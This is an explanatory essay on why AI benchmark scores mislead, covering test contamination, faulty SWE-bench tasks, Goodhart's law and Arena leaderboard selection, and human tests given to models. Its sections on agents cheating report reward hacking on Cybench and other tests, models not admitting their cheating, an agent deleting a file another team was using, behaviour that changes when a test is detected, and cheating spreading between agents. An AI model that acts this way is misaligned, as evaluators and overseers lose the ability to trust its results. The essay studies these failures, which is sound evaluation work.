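Models can also forget test questions they saw earlier in training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, added multiple-choice test questions to the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest got 52% of unseen questions right, 68% of those it had seen four times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. But when a small model saw the questions early and then trained on enough fresh text, even 144 repetitions no longer raised its accuracy. Showing a larger model, OLMo-7B, some test questions four times raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points, but continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

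A few early exposures may therefore do little harm, because the model has more time to forget them than it has with later ones. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), an already trained model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after further training on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% after further training on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks. With 1.2 million clean examples it reached 61.2%, so that much practice on other problems helped more than seeing the answers.

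### Training on the type of task

Unlike memorising particular answers, practising on similar problems can build a skill that works on new ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) consider such practice legitimate but argue that it makes scores hard to compare. They tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the same amount of training computation, models released after November 2023 scored about 19 points higher on GSM8K and 7 points higher on MMLU than older models.

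The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU. The older models improved much more, and the gap between old and new disappeared. Memorised test questions probably weren't the main cause of the gap. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

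Giving every model the same practice allows a fairer comparison of how developers built them. That comparison is less useful to someone choosing a model to use now, because they will benefit from the practice it has already had. If practising on a developer's 600,000 problems made a model better at new arithmetic problems, the improvement is real.

The boundary between practice and contamination isn't sharp. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half with no reworded versions in training. It did not rise on another mystery-story test, but this was a weak check because Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's kind of question but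 not at the broader skill. Scores still rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimate is a natural rate.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions that match the original test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without using language models.

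The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do arithmetic, though not as well as its GSM8K score suggested.

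Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K, so we can't tell from a drop alone what caused it. The absence of a drop doesn't prove that the training data was free of test problems either, because a capable model may solve the new problems anyway, and practice on the benchmark's style can raise both scores, as it did on MuSR.

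Variants of existing problems, like those in *GSM-Symbolic*, take less work to produce than a new set. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an earlier benchmark. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks with two recent models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Qin, Xie and colleagues think the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. Alternatively, the changes may have made the tasks harder, a possibility Zhang and colleagues had guarded against by testing people.

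Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the date when its training data ends. But exams vary in difficulty from year to year, question writers reuse old ideas, and developers may add newer text in later stages of training. Annual exams are also short. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that AI developers often use, has only 30 problems a year.

### Completing the test from a fragment

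Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and had them write the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a selection from MATH, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model completed any problem from a set released after both models. Qwen also completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems but none of the 2025 ones.

This contamination may have misled researchers studying how models learn. Several groups had reported that Qwen's mathematics scores improved even when its training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve remembered answers. But long calculations are a different task from competition problems, so the comparison doesn't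 fully isolate the effect of contamination.

Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions in order, with their answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

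The table shows how much of two tests each model wrote out. It also shows each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, before and after Qin and colleagues marked wrong every question the model had written out. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Base model | HumanEval written out | GSM8K written out | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
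| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first to last, and its GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%. This is harsh because the adjustment also gives no credit for questions the model could have solved without remembering them. The same figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered roughly 86% of the problems it had not written out, compared with about 92% of those it had. It may have memorised some of the problems it didn't write out, so 86% could still be too high. A new set of problems would give a better estimate.

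A long exact match is usually hard to explain unless the model saw the text in training. WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences, is an exception. All four models wrote out about 13% of it, because a model can often construct one sentence of a pair from the other. Completion tests also miss reworded questions and memorised text that the prompt doesn't bring out. Qin and colleagues say that finding no matches doesn't show that the test was absent from a model's training data.

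### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write the change. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

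In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a more reliable version of SWE-bench. Three reviewers had examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part in the review, and Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks contained errors. AI companies made the benchmark a standard part of model announcements. After large early gains, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

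On 23 February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. There may be more among the tasks it didn't audit. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

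These faults made correct solutions fail and also made some passes suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the real project had added this parameter around that version. Passing such a task is better evidence of memory than of programming ability.

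OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential lines of one original fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID number. This shows that all three had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure had added to their scores.

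Scores kept rising after the withdrawal. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% by September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 15 and therefore passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have memorised the fixes or become good at guessing what the tests required, or some of the tasks may have been less faulty than the reviewers thought.

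OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised fixes in SWE-bench Pro and had recommended it as a replacement. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company retracted its recommendation in July 2026. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault that human reviewers chose most often was overly lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass.

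Models have since shown signs of remembering hidden tests elsewhere. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a music task from Terminal-Bench that specified no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. In normal attempts, it mentioned apparent hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be errors.

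### Private and renewed tests

Keeping the questions secret prevents most direct copying. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k for this reason, but to test a company's model they still had to send the questions to its servers. They believed that companies usually don't train on such data, and kept a few extra problems back in case the rest leaked. Even if nobody sees the questions, models can overfit to a private test when developers keep choosing methods that score well on it.

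Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench adds new problems every month from recent competitions and other sources, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). This gives each question less time to enter training data, but a higher score in June than in May may only mean that June's questions were easier. To measure progress, the organisers have to retest older models on the new questions. Replacing questions also doesn't stop developers from training models on the same type of problem.

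The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. Anyone can inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and check OpenAI's example of the missing function name. By contrast, Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark without disclosing its contents or how it was checked. Readers can't tell whether its tests reject correct work or accept bad work. When the company selling the model runs the private test, readers also have to rely on that company's word.

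Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose and what checks they made for leaks. An independent organisation could do this for a private test without publishing its questions. Zhang and colleagues instead promised to release GSM1k once three independently developed open models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Outsiders can then check the questions, but only after people have relied on the scores.

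## What happens when the score becomes the target

High benchmark scores bring AI developers customers and publicity, so developers choose training data, prompts and finished models partly to raise their scores. Goodhart's law predicts that this will make the scores worse evidence of capability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur together.

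### Why the top score is usually too high

Regressional Goodhart can happen even if nobody tries to influence the test. A score depends partly on capability and partly on error, such as luck with the questions. Anyone who picks the model with the highest score is therefore likely to pick one that was lucky. Write a model's score as

S = C + E

where C is its capability and E is the error, with S and C measured as distances from the average model. Suppose C and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The expected capability of a model with score s is then

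s × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation.

To derive this, we choose a fraction b that makes the remainder C − bS uncorrelated with the score S. Because the error is independent of capability, the covariance of C and S is Var(C), and the variance of S is Var(C) + Var(E). The covariance of the remainder with S is therefore Var(C) − b(Var(C) + Var(E)), which is zero when b = Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E)). The remainder and the score are jointly normal, so they are independent if they are uncorrelated. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, and the expected capability at score s is bs.

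If capability has a standard deviation of 4 points and the error has a standard deviation of 2, the variances are 16 and 4, so capability accounts for a fraction of 0.8 of the variance in scores. A model that scores 10 points above the mean is then, on average, only 8 points above the mean in capability. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point in capability, the fraction falls to 0.2. For a model that scores 5 points above the mean, 4 of those points would then be due to luck, on average.

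Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Both are right, since the formula above doesn't remove the error but does let a reader work out how much to discount a high score. If the errors are equally large for every model, the correction also leaves the ranking unchanged. To apply it, though, the reader has to know the usual size of the errors and the average.

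### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, all equally capable, and publishes only the best score. Var(C) is zero among these versions, so the winner's lead over the rest is entirely luck. If each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that all 27 errors are below x points is

Φ(x/2)²⁷

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average of the largest error under this distribution is about 2.0 standard deviations, so the published score will be about 4 points too high. It has a 99% chance of being at least 2 points too high, compared with 16% for a single version tested once. Ten versions would give an average excess of 3.1 points and a hundred would give 5.0, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Someone who sees only the published score can't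 correct it, because the correction depends on the 26 scores that the developer kept back.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported private testing of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. The researchers sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased versions from Meta, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The Arena published a score only for the version that a company released.

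Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained. Instead, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They recommended that the Arena publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

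*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that the size of the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of the votes against an equal rival from 50% to less than 52%. It adds that any company may test as many versions as the Arena has room for, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. It attributes the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap.

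That last point doesn't count against the paper, because a developer that can publish the better of two scores benefits from noise. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. At that stage of voting, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public reply didn't address picking the best of many scores.

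LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after a model's release. The new votes are unaffected by the earlier luck, so once they make up half of the total, about half of the excess is gone. When a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the effect of luck. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

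New votes don't remove every kind of error. If voters like the tone of one of the 27 versions, that version will keep its advantage however many people vote. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and Arena does this if "best" means the model its users prefer. But for someone who wants to know which model is most accurate, an advantage from tone is an error in the score.

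### Raising the score without the capability

Developers can also change a model in ways that raise its score but not its capability, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the same students tend to do well on two school tests, partly because they are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the class in test-taking, this difference between students matters less, and a score on one test predicts the other less well.

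*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with automatic graders. Suppose longer answers are usually better because informative answers tend to be long. A grader trained on such answers may learn to reward length. If a developer then selects answers by their grades, the chosen answers will be longer but no better. Length did correlate with quality in the training answers, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

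Singh and colleagues tested how far training on the Arena's data could raise a score. They kept the amount of training fixed and increased the share of Arena data from none to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about 20% of all the Arena's data, but did not show that either company had trained on it.

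LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure what human voters would have done. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specially on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on one kind of request can raise a benchmark score without much wider improvement, but it doesn't show how much any company has raised its Arena ranking.

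### What the last few points measure

In the extremal form, the score is a good guide to capability over the usual range but not at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that gives low readings in winds stronger than it was designed for. SWE-bench Verified may have become an example. If about 82 of its 500 tasks are faulty, as OpenAI's audit implied, a model can score up to about 84% by solving only sound tasks. To score higher, it has to pass some of the faulty ones, perhaps from memory or by guessing. A rise from 40% to 60% is therefore better evidence of improved programming than a rise from 85% to 97%.

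The formula for regressional Goodhart assumes normal errors, so a higher score always means a higher expected capability, even though the score is too high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). If they are common enough, pushing the score higher can stop helping or even reduce what the score was meant to measure. The formula doesn't cover these cases.

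For example, suppose the standard deviations are still 4 points for capability and 2 for error, but one model in 100 has seen the test answers and gains 20 points from them. A model that scores 10 points above average almost certainly hasn't seen the answers, and its expected capability is about 7.8 points above average. A model that scores 20 points above average has a more than 99% chance of having seen them, and its expected capability is about average. Always choosing the model with the highest score would therefore often mean choosing a less capable model than one with a lower but still good score.

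*Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the change can be sudden. In this example, a reader who checked only models up to 10 points above average would have found the scores quite reliable.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A benchmark example would be a developer who deliberately trains a model on the test answers. An AI agent can also pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. Neither term has to imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

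*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of 22 models. Each model attempted 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which the agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. The grader checks only whether the string is correct. For the audit, a language model reviewed the full record of every attempt, a program searched the records for signs of cheating that the reviewer had missed, and people decided the cases that were still unclear.

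When the models were given no instructions about cheating, 21 of the 22 cheated at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed with no sign of cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records they examined. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader definition, which includes failed attempts to cheat, and partly to the absence of any instruction against cheating.

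Whether a model was forbidden to look up an answer matters for judging its conduct, but not for measuring its capability. A model that couldn't solve the task might have found the same answer in the same way, so a pass obtained this way has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The audit also included runs with instructions to solve the tasks legitimately. The table compares four models, with all figures out of 23 tasks.

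| Model | Passes, no instruction | Honest solutions, no instruction | Honest solutions, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same number of passes, but one solved almost twice as many tasks honestly as the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also tied, with nine honest solutions against two. Pass rates alone don't show either difference.

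But counting only honest solutions can understate what a model can do. When told not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks honestly, one more than it had originally passed, so it had evidently been able to do many of the tasks on which it had cheated. Across all the models, the instruction raised the average share of honest solutions from 26.1% to 36.0%. Their capability is therefore probably closer to 36% than to either of the original figures. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that differences of up to four tasks may be due to chance.

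Even with the instruction, cheating occurred in 14.7% of passes. A sterner version that threatened automatic failure reduced this to 5.9%, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass. So as well as giving an instruction, evaluators have to read the records or design the test so that cheating doesn't work.

Designing such a test is difficult. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten prominent agent benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the audit showed that an agent could get a near-perfect score on most of them without solving a single task. An agent that exploited these weaknesses would have a false-pass rate close to 100% on those benchmarks. Wang and colleagues observe that models cheat even without being trained on a particular test, and argue that designers should build security into benchmarks from the start.

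### When cheating decides the result

A score can depend almost entirely on how the evaluators count cheating. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success (METR, 2026).

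Leaving out the runs with cheating didn't solve the problem, because it removed the data for several of the long tasks. The trade magazine R&D World reports that the resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate is also far outside the range the test was built for. According to the news site The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

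*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. This review takes time, and AISI worries it will become harder as models find less obvious ways to cheat.

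Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability in AISI's tests or in the Cybench audit. AISI thinks a model's training matters a great deal. Many developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Kouremetis and colleagues cite Højmark and others, who found that this training makes models more sensitive to a grader's preferences than to what the user or developer intended. If so, Goodhart's law applies during training, before anyone tests the model on a public benchmark.

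### Newer models cheat less

If training can encourage cheating, different training may reduce it, and some of the newest models cheat far less. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, including one for cheating on ordinary tasks. The tracker lists 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

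The improvement is not universal. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both tested in November, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. A reader therefore can't assume that a model passed without cheating just because it is new.

These rates also don't show how much cheating there would now be on Cybench, because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, which is a bad way to complete a task but isn't the same as copying an answer. The opportunities to cheat also differ between tests. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents no internet access, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated. In the Cybench audit, where agents could search the web, six other Anthropic models tried to cheat on an average of 44.2% of tasks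 when they weren't told not to, the highest rate for any company.

A low cheating rate is itself a behavioural test result, and it may not carry over to other conditions. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so their behaviour during an evaluation may not be typical of ordinary use.

Working with other agents can also change how often a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An evaluator who tested each agent separately would have had little warning of this.

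## Tests made for people and animals, given to machines

Even when a model passes a test on questions it has never seen, the result can mislead if the test relies on facts about people that aren't true of machines. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a pedestrian from a photograph of one on the side of a bus, because anyone who sees well enough to drive can do that. A self-driving car could pass the same test and later brake for such a photograph.

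In psychology, a test has measurement invariance across two groups if it measures the same thing in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this invariance necessary for comparing the groups' scores, and argues that researchers should check for it before interpreting a model's score on a human test.

Personality questionnaires often fail this check. People's answers to the Big Five Inventory-2 fall into five clusters, because someone who agrees that they are talkative, for example, usually disagrees that they are quiet. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and others that gave the questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and the five clusters did not appear. A standard measure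 of consistency between answers still looked acceptable, so a routine check would have missed the problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that a model could score low on a sexism questionnaire and still show bias in use.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers can trust short exams because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, according to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose it.

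To state this exactly, let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to the texts it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. Let c be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following is true of every f in H:

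if f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c

Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models can hold exactly the same interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it would be enough if every wrong interpretation a model might hold led to a wrong answer to at least one keystone question. But while teachers have long experience of students' mistakes, nobody has a comparable list for language models.

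The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked each model to define a concept, then to classify examples, write its own and edit others. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly identified the word as non-rhyming.

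The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification rate is on a doubled scale, where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

A correct definition was therefore very weak evidence that a model could use the concept. Only 5.8% of the definitions were wrong. If models couldn't use the concept in 40% of cases, and all the wrong definitions fell in those cases, they would still have defined it correctly in 34.2 of every 40. The false-pass rate would then be at least 85.5%, and the likelihood ratio at most about 1.17. Requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition improved the prediction only modestly.

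In a second experiment, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded their own answers. Their grades were wrong about 31% of the time (0.62 on the doubled scale). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But that holds only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding, and some may be slips.

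A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the experiments for having no human comparison. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so stating a definition correctly may not show understanding in people either. The post also objects that doubling the failure rates makes them look worse. It halves all of them, but the paper describes the doubling only for classification in the first experiment. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

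Mancoridis and colleagues' main claim is that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, which needs a comparison with people. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The percentages don't affect the logical point that a short exam can be trusted only when examiners know what kinds of misunderstanding to expect.

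### False-belief tests

Psychologists use false-belief tests to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, want and believe. In the best-known version, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the box, where the marble is, and most five-year-olds choose the basket.

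The test is good at detecting a small child's usual mistake, which is to answer from their own knowledge. It also relies on the child not having heard the story and its answer many times before. A language model may have been trained on many copies of both, because psychologists have been writing about these stories since the 1980s.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 new tasks. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what she will think is inside. Each task included three control stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of every story. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve the task, so it couldn't succeed by assuming that the character was always wrong.

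GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough, since studies of children usually use less strict scoring. The controls mattered much more for an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003. It had solved 90% of the original tasks, but only 60% after Kosinski revised them and 20% when it also had to pass the controls.

Ullman (2023) responded to Kosinski's first version in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which made small changes to two of the stories. When a bag of popcorn labelled as chocolate was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. The model made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moved a cat from a basket to a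 box, and the model gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket. The answers were so fragile that an accidental double space in one prompt had reversed the result, an error Ullman later corrected.

Kosinski argued that we must either credit the models with theory of mind or doubt that the tests measure it in people. Ullman rejects this choice. We know things about children besides their test answers, including that they have read far less than a language model, so a test can be valid for children even if it is suspect for a machine.

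Kosinski replied that a few failures on altered versions of two tasks don't show how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might not have understood transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found support for the second point in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Ullman's variations had shown that passing the original tasks was weak evidence of theory of mind, but failing the variations is also weak evidence that a model lacks it, since the failure may have another cause.

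Ullman's examples no longer reflect what models can do. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on the same kinds of change, in case newer models had seen the originals. Models that reason in writing before they answer coped better with the changes. The researchers attribute this to finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Difficult cases remained in 2025, when Sclar and others used an automated search to find stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on those stories was 9%.

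Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, moved further from the familiar stories by having 28 models play a game. The model reads who was in the room when objects were moved, then learns that one player, who may be a teammate, must name what is in a container. It can do nothing, tell that player something, or ask another player for information, but it loses half a point if it tells or asks. It should therefore inform a teammate only if the teammate doesn't know what is in the container or is wrong about it.

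When asked to judge what others knew without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest models matched people. Adding irrelevant events to the story had little effect, but adding changes in what a character knew made the models less accurate. This suggests that they were tracking what characters knew, not just matching patterns in the text.

Even these models did little better than chance at recognising when they lacked information, unless they could reason in writing first. The ten people Ackerman tested did about equally well on all the tasks. For these models, success at telling when a teammate had missed something did not predict success at noticing when they had missed something themselves, although an examiner used to testing people would expect the two abilities to go together.

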